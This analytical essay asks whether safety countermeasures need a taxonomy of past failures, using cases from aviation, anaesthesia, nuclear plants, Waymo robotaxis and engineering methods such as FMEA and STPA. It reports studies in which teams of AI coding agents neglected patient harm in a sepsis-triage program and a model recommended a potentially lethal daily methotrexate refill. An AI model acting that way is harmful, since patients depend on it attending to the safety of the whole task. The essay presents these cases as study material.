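Take an invented fleet of automated cars with three classes of failure and enough money for one countermeasure:

| Class | Incidents a year | Serious injuries per incident | Injuries a year | Share left unprevented | Injuries prevented |
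|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom braking | 400 | 0.01 | 4 | 25% | 3 |
| Blocked emergency vehicle | 60 | 0.05 | 3 | 10% | 2.7 |
| Missed pedestrian | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 60% | 4 |

The regulator should start with missed pedestrians, because the measure against them prevents the most injuries, lowering the total from 17 to 13 a year. Phantom braking is the most common failure, with 400 of the 480 incidents, and the measure against blocking emergency vehicles prevents the largest share of the incidents it targets, but neither measure would prevent as many injuries.

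The calculation is harder when one measure affects two classes of failure. A more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but also brakes more often when no pedestrian is there. If it increased this phantom braking by half, it would cause two more injuries a year, and its net benefit would fall from four injuries prevented to two. Phantom braking would then be the better place to start. The regulator could notice this only if the records kept the two classes separate.

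The hardest number to obtain is *u*. Engineers can estimate it in advance, but to confirm it someone has to count the failures in the class before and after the countermeasure takes effect, using the same definition of the class both times.

### Sound aircraft that hit the ground

In the late 1960s, hundreds of people died when crews in full control of aircraft with no faults flew into hillsides or the sea without realising how close they were. Each crash had its own explanation, such as a misread chart or a misunderstanding with a controller, so each seemed to need its own fix.

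In the early 1970s, researchers began to study the crashes now called controlled flight into terrain as a group, and concluded that a device warning the crew of approaching ground could have prevented many of them. The FAA has required such a device, the ground proximity warning system, on US airliners since 1974. Researchers had therefore grouped the crashes before the FAA required the countermeasure, although Boeing engineers did not give the group its present name until the late 1970s.

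TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in December 1974, belongs to this class. Clearer wording between controllers and pilots would have addressed the misunderstanding that caused the crash. A ground warning works regardless of why the aircraft is too low, as long as it comes early enough. The TWA crew had a warning horn connected to the radio altimeter, but according to the Flight Safety Foundation, it first sounded only about six seconds before impact.

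The early warning systems used a radio altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, and calculated from changes in that height how fast the ground was approaching. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* explains that they could not detect terrain ahead, so an aircraft flying towards a steep slope got its warning too late. An enhanced version, introduced in 1996, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain and obstacles. It was designed to prevent crashes into steep terrain, in effect a subclass of failures that the earlier systems largely did not prevent.

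Honeywell (2014), which makes the system, estimates that terrain crashes fell from about one in 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million. Uniting Aviation reports that the rate has fallen sevenfold since 1998 and that almost 99% of flights now have some form of terrain warning. *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006), a report for the FAA, found that no US-registered aeroplane with the enhanced system had had such a crash.

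But the TWA crash also led to calls for confidential reporting and for changes in how controllers talk to pilots. Controllers got their own low-altitude alarms, airlines trained crews to challenge a captain's mistakes, and satellite navigation made it harder to get lost. If all these changes had made flying three times safer in general, measures aimed specifically at terrain would account for only a factor of about 2.3 of the sevenfold fall.

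*Did Technology Improve Safety?* found that the situation improved after the devices became mandatory on commercial aircraft, and that most terrain crashes involved general aviation (private and other non-airline flying), which the rule did not fully cover. The two kinds of flying are only roughly comparable, since private pilots also tend to have less training and simpler instruments.

Terrain crashes have not stopped, and Flight Safety Foundation cites 42 fatal ones involving larger aircraft from 2008 to 2017, with 892 deaths. The International Air Transport Association examined 51 accidents and incidents and found that in 47% of them the pilots had not responded adequately to the warning, a failure that a better sensor would do little to prevent.

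Grouping the crashes into one class helped justify making every airline buy ground alarms. A long series of crashes that the same equipment could have prevented is a much better argument for such a requirement than one misread chart. The class also let regulators count crashes of this kind afterwards. The case does not show that inventing the alarm required a taxonomy, since an engineer could have thought of it after a single crash.

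### Disconnected breathing tubes

Anaesthetists learned from far fewer cases. For *Preventable Anesthesia Mishaps* (1978), Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues interviewed 47 anaesthetists at one American teaching hospital. They used a modified form of the critical-incident technique, which psychologists had developed for military aviation, and asked about preventable mistakes and equipment failures the anaesthetists had seen, including those that harmed nobody. They collected 359 incidents and sorted them by 23 kinds of detail.

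Human error accounted for 82% of the incidents and outright equipment failure for only 14%. Frequent problems included breathing circuits that came apart, unintended changes in gas flow and mixed-up syringes. Cooper and colleagues also recorded contributing factors, and found that the design of the equipment had encouraged many of the human errors. Without that finding, these percentages could have led to a campaign for more careful anaesthetists.

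Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national ones in 1986. The Harvard standards, which Cooper helped to write, required an anaesthetist to stay in the room, blood pressure and heart rate to be checked regularly, and an alarm to detect a disconnected breathing circuit while a ventilator was in use. The alarm is an unusually direct example of a class of failure leading to a countermeasure, because disconnections were among the most common incidents in the 1978 study.

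It is harder to show that the standards saved lives. John Eichhorn, who led the work on them, reviewed about a million anaesthetics given to relatively healthy patients in the Harvard hospitals. Before the standards, there were ten serious accidents, five of them fatal, in 757,000 anaesthetics. Afterwards there was one accident and no deaths in 244,000. Both rates fell, as they would if the standards worked, but the fall could be due to chance. At the old rates, one would expect 3.2 accidents and 1.6 deaths in the later period, with about a 17% chance of one accident or none and about a 20% chance of no deaths.

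Other changes came at the same time. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger, spread quickly in the 1980s. Malpractice insurance was expensive, which gave hospitals a reason to act regardless of the research. The benefit of the oximeter itself is also hard to isolate. In a trial with 20,802 patients that Møller and colleagues published in 1993, staff with oximeters detected many more episodes of low oxygen, but the groups did not differ significantly in deaths or overall complications. The result for deaths is not very surprising, because at Eichhorn's earlier death rate of about one in 150,000, the expected number of anaesthetic deaths among that many patients is 0.14.

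Estimates of how far anaesthetic deaths fell differ widely. The US Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* reported a decline from two deaths per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 or 300,000 in the late 1990s. Robert Lagasse disputed this in 2002 and estimated about one death per 13,000 from his own hospitals' data. The estimates depend heavily on whether a study includes very sick patients and on who decides that the anaesthetic caused a death. Cooper's classes directed attention to disconnections and similar mishaps, but no one can say how many lives this saved.

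### The warning that stayed inside the company

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Coolant escaped through it, but the water level reading in one part of the system rose. The operators concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes, they realised the valve was open and shut another valve to stop the leak. The reactor was running at only about 9% of full power, and the core was undamaged.

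Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, understood what had nearly happened. In February 1978, one of them, Bert Dunn, warned in an internal memo that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. He wanted the company to tell the operators of all its plants when they must leave the emergency cooling on. Colleagues had questions about the advice, the memo stalled, and the company sent out no new instructions.

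On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in another reactor made by the same company, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators saw the same misleading level reading and also cut back the cooling. This reactor had been running at nearly full power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

Dunn classified the Davis-Besse incident correctly more than a year before the accident. His description, that operators may stop the cooling because of a misleading water level, pointed to a new instruction for every similar plant, whatever had caused the leak. If the incident had been filed under "valve failure", the natural response would have been a better valve for Davis-Besse. The new instruction prevented nothing because it never reached the operators. United Airlines had likewise warned only its own pilots about the approach on which TWA 514 later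 crashed.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose work includes sharing lessons among plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission created an office to analyse operating experience.

### What organisations did after AI incidents

For AI, the largest collection of responses to failures is the one in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, which covers 9,705 press articles. Its starting point was a taxonomy of mitigations from MIT, built from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. A language model extracted the actions that each article described, grouped them in batches and proposed categories. The researchers compared these with the MIT taxonomy by hand and added four categories for actions that did not fit:

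- Corrective and restrictive actions, such as switching off a feature or pausing a rollout.
- Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits, investigations and fines.
- Financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation or a ban on buying a product.
- Avoidance and denial, in which an organisation rejects responsibility or disputes that there was any harm.

Switching a system off is one of the most obvious responses to a failure, yet a list based on 13 frameworks left it out, which is a good argument for looking at actual incidents. The fourth category, which covers denial, shows the limit of the method, because the taxonomy includes denial alongside repairs even though the researchers describe it as a way to limit liability, not to reduce harm.

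The study can't show which countermeasures work, despite its title. In one example, the model extracted nine actions that YouTube took after disturbing videos appeared in its app for children, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and the use of machine learning to find harmful content. The data don't show whether children saw fewer such videos afterwards.

In this scheme, a recall that worked and a recall that failed would get the same label.

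### Robotaxis and school buses

In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly filmed Waymo's driverless cars passing buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals.

Waymo gave the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a function to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo found the defect in October while investigating a rise in such events. It installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on a formal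 recall in December. It linked 12 citations to the defect, all from before the last cars received the fix, and reported no collisions.

Austin's school district recorded more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the January incident. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB is still investigating the probable cause, but a fix to the rule about priority vehicles could hardly have corrected a person's wrong answer.

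Some of the earlier violations may have had other causes too. Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January. About 20 of them were from before 11 December, well above the 12 that Waymo linked to the defect. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025, a count that starts three months before the faulty release.

An analyst who classified these events by cause could therefore call the recall a success, since the fix may well have removed the defect it targeted. But classified by failure mode, as cars passing a stopped school bus, the problem was not solved. The failure mode matters more to the safety of a child crossing the road, and it gave regulators a reason to keep investigating. A class can also be too broad to point to a countermeasure. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked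 SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6. A class called "danger to schoolchildren" would include that crash, but no change to how cars treat school buses would have prevented it.

It is less clear how bad the record is. Austin police issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles in the same school year, so Waymo's 24 are a tiny share. But the police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of those who received one in the first term did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is somewhat unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. A real difference, though, is that a driver can learn from a fine, whereas all the cars in a fleet can repeat an error until the software or the remote assistance changes. Calculating a fair rate would require knowing how often the cars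 met a stopped bus. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo mentions thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, but that figure doesn't give a rate for Austin.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This may reflect a real improvement, since the company had kept working on the problem and had collected data on bus lights with the Austin schools. But part of that period was the summer holiday, when few school buses run.

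### When every agent leaves safety to another

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can run the same task with and without a countermeasure. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for teams of AI agents, which can behave less safely than a single agent using the same model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose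 between missing more cases and overspending.

Each team had a manager, which divided the work, and eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about five for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer can't predict from one task how a team will do on another.

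Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help when others are present. To check, they had a language model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Agents in teams kept to their own modules, even when they saw a problem that a single agent would have dealt with.

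Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Once the analysis adjusted for differences in testing, noticing and fixing, the gap was about four points and no longer statistically significant. Those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the original gap. This is a statistical association, since nobody assigned teams at random to notice harm. On the recommender task, the link was weaker, and the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

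The tests of remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which teams got which remedy. Having agents review each other's code did not help consistently, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The best single remedy on the sepsis task was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, which raised the score by about 26 points on average. A safety specification from the manager added about 15 points, apparently by making agents more cautious, since it did not lead them to test more. The two together added about 32 points and were the most reliable remedy on both software tasks, although with Opus 4.6 they only partly closed the gap on the recommender task.

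The diagnosis helps to explain these results, because a reviewer can catch a mistake in a module, but in these teams the modules could be fine while nobody checked the whole system. A developer who had classified the failures as "poor code" would probably have chosen more review. The class came from social psychology and from studies of disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, so it was based on experience, though of people rather than AI. All the agents ran on Anthropic's models and worked on artificial tasks, so a hospital would still have to test the remedy on its own system.

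### Reviewing one clinical failure at a time

Hospitals have their own tradition of learning from failure. At morbidity and mortality conferences, surgeons discuss a case that went badly in order to change practice, without blaming individuals. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose the same for clinical AI. Staff report a harmful event or near miss, preserve the request, the output and any logs, and pass the case to a panel. The panel classifies it in four linked steps:

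trigger → mechanism → clinical pathway → corrective action

The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, and the mechanism is the process that produced the risk. The clinical pathway is the effect on the patient's care. The corrective action is what the hospital will change, with a named owner and a deadline. Incident schemes rarely include a place for corrective action.

In one example, a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks for more methotrexate, which is taken once a week for her condition. Her old records do not state how often she takes it, and her bottle is wrongly labeled for daily use. Claude Opus 4.7 recommends refilling it for daily use, which could kill her. The trigger is the incomplete record combined with the wrong label. The mechanism is that the model deferred to a wrong source, and the pathway is a dangerous prescription if the doctor accepts the recommendation.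 The corrective actions include an automatic check of the dosing frequency on methotrexate prescriptions and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills.

The panel looks for every point at which someone or something could have stopped the error, without having to decide whether the model or the doctor was at fault. This suits cases like the heart monitor that showed a "normal" rhythm during a heart attack. If the logs are missing, the panel records that as a weakness to correct.

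Mui and colleagues tried the scheme on five illustrative cases. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 labels, four per case, but both had co-written the paper. The sample is also too small to prove much, as with Bajaj's perfect score. No hospital has yet tested whether the reviews reduce repeat failures.

The five cases also show how the wording of a class can hide a shared remedy. In four of them, the request already contained the fact that should have changed the advice: a blood thinner, a child's weight, an earlier blood clot, or years of steroid treatment. But the five mechanisms all have different names, including a failure to recognise a drug interaction and a failure to calculate a dose, so a hospital that counted them by name would see five unrelated problems and make five repairs. If the panel grouped the four cases as "known safety rule not applied to information in the request", it might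 decide to run all the model's drug recommendations through conventional prescription-checking software.

### Collecting reports without learning from them

Healthcare also provides the best reason to doubt that more records will improve safety. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015), who later analysed the Tempe crash, notes that incident reporting is among the most widespread safety strategies in healthcare. He objects that hospitals have spent years building forms, categories and databases while neglecting the work of turning incidents into improvements. Patient Safety Learning's summary of the article condenses this to "we collect too much and do too little".

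Falls made up about 340,000, or a fifth, of 1.7 million incidents reported to a national system of Britain's National Health Service. Another report of a patient slipping on the way to the bathroom will probably add nothing new. Repeated reports of the same kind of incident may even mean that the hospital is learning little from incidents its staff report well.

This criticism also applies to classification. *Incident reporting and patient safety* describes how much effort goes into classification systems in the hope that the classes will produce useful information. It cites Charles Billings, who helped create NASA's confidential aviation reporting system, as warning against treating reporting as the main thing. Pronovost, in *What to do with healthcare Incident Reporting Systems*, adds that hospitals cannot use voluntary reports to compare organisations or to follow changes over time. If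 so, a regulator cannot use them to check whether a countermeasure works either.

One reply to the criticism is to centre reporting on learning within each hospital or practice, where staff know the ward and can change it. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) summarises an article that proposes this while accepting much of the criticism. Macrae also wants to keep reporting, and calls for more investigation and better ways to share the findings.

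Cooper's study supports this reply. Its 359 incidents came from interviews in which the researchers could ask what had happened and why, and they contributed more to a known countermeasure than most of those 340,000 reports of falls could have. Hospitals could estimate the rate of common events like falls from a sample of wards and keep their investigators for unusual or serious cases. To check a countermeasure, regulators can look for a source that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as the cameras on Austin's buses that film drivers who pass illegally.

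Davis-Besse showed that lessons learned within one organisation may not reach others. A hospital that adds a methotrexate check after a near miss protects its own patients, but patients at other hospitals with the same model remain at risk until someone tells those hospitals. Mui and colleagues therefore suggest shared collections of anonymised cases. Each hospital would still need someone responsible for reading the cases and the authority to change its prescribing software.

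## Countermeasures that do not wait for a taxonomy

A hospital can share a case only after a failure has endangered somebody. If regulators always waited to collect and classify such cases before acting, the people in the early cases would go unprotected. Suppose a class of failure makes up 1% of incidents. A regulator would need about 300 incidents for a 95% chance of seeing that class at least once. If one incident in ten injures someone, about 30 people will have been hurt by then, and the records will contain only about three examples of the class.

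### The case against waiting

A new system has no record of failures to classify. Dong and colleagues point out that engineers usually assure safety by following standards based on long experience, and that systems with learned components lack validated standards of this kind. Records of older systems may not make up for this. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that new technology changes how accidents happen.

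Some accidents are also too severe to wait for and learn from. A faulty update that disabled the brakes of a whole fleet could kill hundreds of people in a day and give a regulator only one data point.

Keeping self-driving cars off the road until the list of failures is complete would also lead to injuries. At the injury-crash rates Waymo reports, human drivers would have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its robotaxis.

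The alternative is to start from what must not happen. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) argues that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but can still prevent whole classes of accidents by analysing hazards. One of its examples is a connector designed to reduce wiring errors. A plug that fits only the right socket prevents a wrong connection whether the electrician is tired, badly trained or reading an old diagram.

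### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have analysed failures in advance since the 1940s. The best-known method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe in these steps:

1. List the functions of a system, or the steps of a process.
2. For each one, list the ways it could go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
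4. Find the cause and score how often it is likely to occur.
5. List the controls that could reveal the failure and score how likely they are to miss it, with 10 for a failure that would almost certainly go unnoticed.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, work through a generic example from medical imaging. A model marks possible tumours on a scan, and a physician uses the result to decide on treatment. Four of their rows show how the scoring works:

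| Cause of failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware breaks down | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model receives unsuitable input | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Model is not robust, so small changes in the scan can upset it | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
| Physician misinterprets the data | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |

Mercolli and colleagues had no failure record for the model, so they assumed the worst about its robustness and gave it a 10 for detection, which put it at the top of the list. A hospital could do the same on the day it buys a system.

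They then drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. A faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physician also fails to notice the fault, so they would lower the detection score in a second round. If it fell from 10 to 3, the model's risk priority number would drop from 240 to 72, below the number for the physician's own mistakes. But the lower score is justified only if physicians catch most of the model's errors, and automation complacency makes that less likely.

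A more basic weakness of the risk priority number is that, used alone, it can give a possible death the same priority as a minor delay. A failure that could kill a patient (severity 10) but seldom occurs (2) and usually gets noticed (3) scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. A failure that causes a minor delay (3), occurs fairly often (5) and escapes notice a little more easily (4) also scores 3 × 5 × 4 = 60.

The scores are ranks, so multiplying them distorts the differences between failures. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, an occurrence score of 1 means the failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and a 10 means more than 5%. A failure that scores 10 is therefore at least 500 times as frequent as one that scores 1, but its score is only ten times as high. For detection, the chance of missing the failure increases at least 2,000-fold, from less than one in 10,000 to more than one in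 five. Two failures at opposite ends of both scales therefore differ by a factor of 100 in the product of these scores, but by a factor of at least a million in how often they happen unnoticed.

Mercolli and colleagues themselves question whether multiplying the scores makes sense, and they note that the scores are subjective because reliable data on failures are often missing. An analyst can avoid the worst mistakes by reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores. This protects patients when the ranking places a severe failure too low, but it doesn't help the analyst choose between two failures that could both kill.

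### Accidents in which nothing breaks

FMEA covers the ways each part or step could fail, so it can miss accidents in which every part works. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the legs unfolded as planned during the descent, and sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration and sent a brief signal to the computer, as required. The computer then shut down the engines, as it was specified to do after a signal from the footpads, and the lander fell to the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

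A more reliable footpad sensor would have sent the same signal. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* therefore treats unsafe interactions between parts as a cause of accidents, alongside failures of the parts. The lane-keeping system that correctly follows an obsolete road marking is an AI example.

Analysts using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in the handbook, look for dangerous commands instead of broken parts. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies it to an emergency braking system controlled by reinforcement learning. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, here damage to the car or its surroundings and injury to people. They draw the control loop, in which sensors send data to the controller, which commands the brakes. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, look for the causes, and turn them into safety requirements.

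STPA recognises four types of unsafe command. The table applies them to braking for a pedestrian, with invented examples.

| Type | Unsafe command | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car doesn't brake for a person ahead | The camera misses someone in dark clothes | Radar alone can trigger braking |
| Given when it is unsafe | The car brakes hard on an empty road with a truck close behind | The camera reports a shadow as a person | Two sensors must agree before the car brakes hard |
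| Wrong time or order | The car brakes too late to stop | The software discards the person's earlier positions | Keep the positions when the class changes |
| Wrong duration | The car releases the brakes while the person is still in the road | The detector loses her for several frames | Keep braking until the car stops or a second sensor shows a clear road |

Engineers can ask these questions without an accident record. But the answers lead to conflicting requirements, one allowing a single sensor to trigger braking and another requiring two. Engineers might compromise by having the vehicle brake gently when one sensor reports a person and hard when two do. To tell whether that is safer, they would need to know how often each sensor misses people and how often it raises false alarms, and the method can't provide those rates.

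Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to learning systems and found that most looked only at the system in operation. Their table lists two that also covered its development. They extended the method so that a developer's decision, such as an incomplete reward function, counts as a possible unsafe action. They rate their own version as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but slower and more difficult. Those ratings don't show whether the extra analysis prevents failures.

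Rismani and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image generator, spending 10 to 12 hours on each method for each part they examined. For the step of preparing the training data, they found 22 failure modes with FMEA and 22 unsafe actions with STPA. Both methods revealed that a filter for foreign-language text might remove new English words, a problem the researchers had not seen reported before. Only STPA revealed that the safety team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The exercise shows that analysts can produce a useful list of hazards in days, although an image generator is not a critical system and nobody checked how many of the predicted problems occurred.

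### What practitioners thought of the methods

For the earlier study *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. None had expertise in safety engineering. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The participants then discussed each method for about ten minutes and talked through how they would apply it to a system they had assessed. The order of the methods alternated between interviews. Nobody carried out a full analysis, so the study recorded first impressions.

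Participants strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would both give useful structure to their work. They thought FMEA paid too little attention to how people use a system. STPA did better on this, though some worried that its feedback loops would oversimplify social effects. Participants could name failure modes easily but doubted they could find them all. They also found it hard to divide a large model into separate functions, or to analyse a general-purpose model with no defined use.

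Many participants expected their companies to resist STPA. Product teams earn recognition for launches, and participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before investing in it. An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, with eight participants, was less favourable, concluding that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

A good first impression doesn't show that either method finds the important hazards. The practical objections deserve more weight, because the participants knew their own companies well. But a hospital or power company with trained safety engineers might find the methods much easier to adopt.

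### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

Some countermeasures need no list of failure modes. Yu and colleagues suggest making the AI's task easier, which reduces the chance of failure, or giving it less responsibility, which reduces the harm. For example, an aircraft could use an AI component only at airports for which its developers have training data. A carmaker could let a learned component recognise objects while conventional software plans the route and controls the car.

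Limits on operating conditions depend on designers knowing which conditions are easy. Yu and colleagues rate motorway driving as less complex than city driving because traffic there is more predictable, yet Waymo lost access to California's freeways after its cars entered areas closed for construction.

The limits also have to be enforced, because written guidance alone may not keep a system out of conditions it cannot handle. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), the NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify the crossing truck and that the car let its driver use the automation in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

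Another measure is a simple backup controller, which Valiaveedu calls a "Guardian Angel". This conventional system runs in parallel with the AI and takes over when the risk rises. In a nuclear plant, it could be the reactor protection system. Engineers can verify the backup thoroughly because it is simple, and developers can improve the AI's performance without proving that it never fails.

The switching rule decides when the backup takes over. For a car approaching an obstacle at speed *v*, with a reaction delay *τ* and a braking deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

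*d* = *vτ* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

At 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second), with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop. The backup must therefore take over before the gap shrinks to 21 metres, whether the AI missed the obstacle, misclassified it or crashed.

Dobbe explains that any controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the system and a model of how the system behaves. The backup's goal is to avoid a collision. It acts through the brakes, observes the gap with a range sensor and uses the formula as its model. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 55 metres. A backup that still assumes a dry road will take control 34 metres too late. Valiaveedu classes such problems as monitoring failures, in which the system sets a wrong limit, fails to track changing conditions, or fails to keep the machine within a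 correct limit.

A simple backup also works only when simple instruments can measure the danger, such as rising temperature or a closing gap. No simple instrument can detect that a hospital model has overlooked a tumour, or that a row of cones closes a lane. If one could, the developers probably would not have needed a learned component for the job.

The backup may just stop the machine, but stopping often isn't safe. A robotaxi that halts in a traffic lane can block a fire engine, and an aircraft can't halt in the air. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses a system that uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. If the pump stopped whenever the model behaved oddly, the patient's blood sugar could rise dangerously. A dose preset by a doctor, and an alarm, might be a better fallback. A grid operator that distrusts its demand forecast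 can't switch off the grid, but it can use last week's demand instead.

Designers can also have a separate system check each critical decision. Yu and colleagues recommend diverse checks, using either another AI component or conventional software. A check against a fixed dosage table is more likely to catch a language model's dangerous prescription than a check by a second language model with similar training. Someone must also decide in advance what happens when the system and its check disagree. In a hospital, a pharmacist can review the case, but a self-driving car has to respond within a fraction of a second.

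### What advance measures take from experience

Defenders of taxonomy can reply that advance analysis also depends on past failures. The study of the image generator drew much of its information from workshops with artists, where a researcher had presented an existing taxonomy of harms. Rismani and colleagues had little trouble following the steps of STPA when they applied it to the insulin system and to a sepsis alert for premature babies. But they found existing taxonomies, industry regulations and research with affected communities more suitable for identifying losses from AI than the traditional safety categories alone. After the interviews with practitioners, the researchers also called for taxonomies of harm, failure and hazard to guide such analyses.

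Analysts need experience, but it can come from other systems. A hospital can know from decades of medicine that a late sepsis diagnosis may kill a baby, even without any reports about AI alerts. Knowledge of causes is harder to get from other systems. Qi and colleagues note that a fuller list of causes for their braking system would require experts in reinforcement learning, and even experts can hardly list a cause that nobody has yet encountered or imagined.

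A related objection is that designers must decide in advance what a monitor should detect. A robotaxi can't hand control to a backup in a construction zone unless some part of it recognises the zone, so its designers have to think of construction zones first. Measuring physical danger directly, as the range sensor does, avoids some of this problem. But if a car drives slowly into an empty closed lane, the range sensor detects no danger until a worker steps out.

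Researchers can test measures in experiments and clinical trials, so the remaining reply, that only incident data can show whether a measure worked, is too strong. But for rare failures, trials would have to be enormous, and overall accident totals are a poor substitute for classified incidents. Suppose a sector has 1,000 injuries a year, 40 of them from one class of failure, and a new measure halves that class. The total falls by 2%, to 980, but two yearly totals of this size can easily differ by 45 by chance. Within the class, a fall from 40 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in 100 times.

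These examples contradict the strong version of the claim, that no effective countermeasure is possible without a taxonomy drawn from experience. The Volvo braking system that Uber had switched off avoided the pedestrian in most simulations of the Tempe crash, and its designers did not need a list of the ways Uber's software could fail. They surely knew a great deal about crashes caused by human drivers, and a defender of the claim might count that knowledge as a taxonomy. But if any knowledge of accidents counts, the strong version means only that engineers should understand the danger they are guarding against.

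The weak version is easier to defend. Advance analysis lets a regulator choose sensible first measures, but the ranking depends on guessed frequencies, which may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The regulator still needs stable classes to check the measures against rare failures.

### Starting with a provisional taxonomy

A regulator or company can use both approaches by starting with a provisional taxonomy and correcting it. Yu and colleagues describe risk work as continuing from design into operation, where engineers look for hazards that they did not discover earlier. Take an invented water company that lets a learned model control the pumps filling a storage tank:

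1. Before switching the model on, engineers use FMEA and STPA to list possible failures, such as under-predicted demand and late commands. They estimate how often each will occur.
2. They fit a float switch that takes over the pumps whenever the water leaves a fixed range, whatever the model commands.
3. Each time the switch takes over, the control system saves the model's inputs, outputs and software version. An engineer assigns the event to a class or marks it "unclassified".
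4. Every few months, the engineers replace their estimates with the observed counts, examine the unclassified events and revise both the list and the safeguards.

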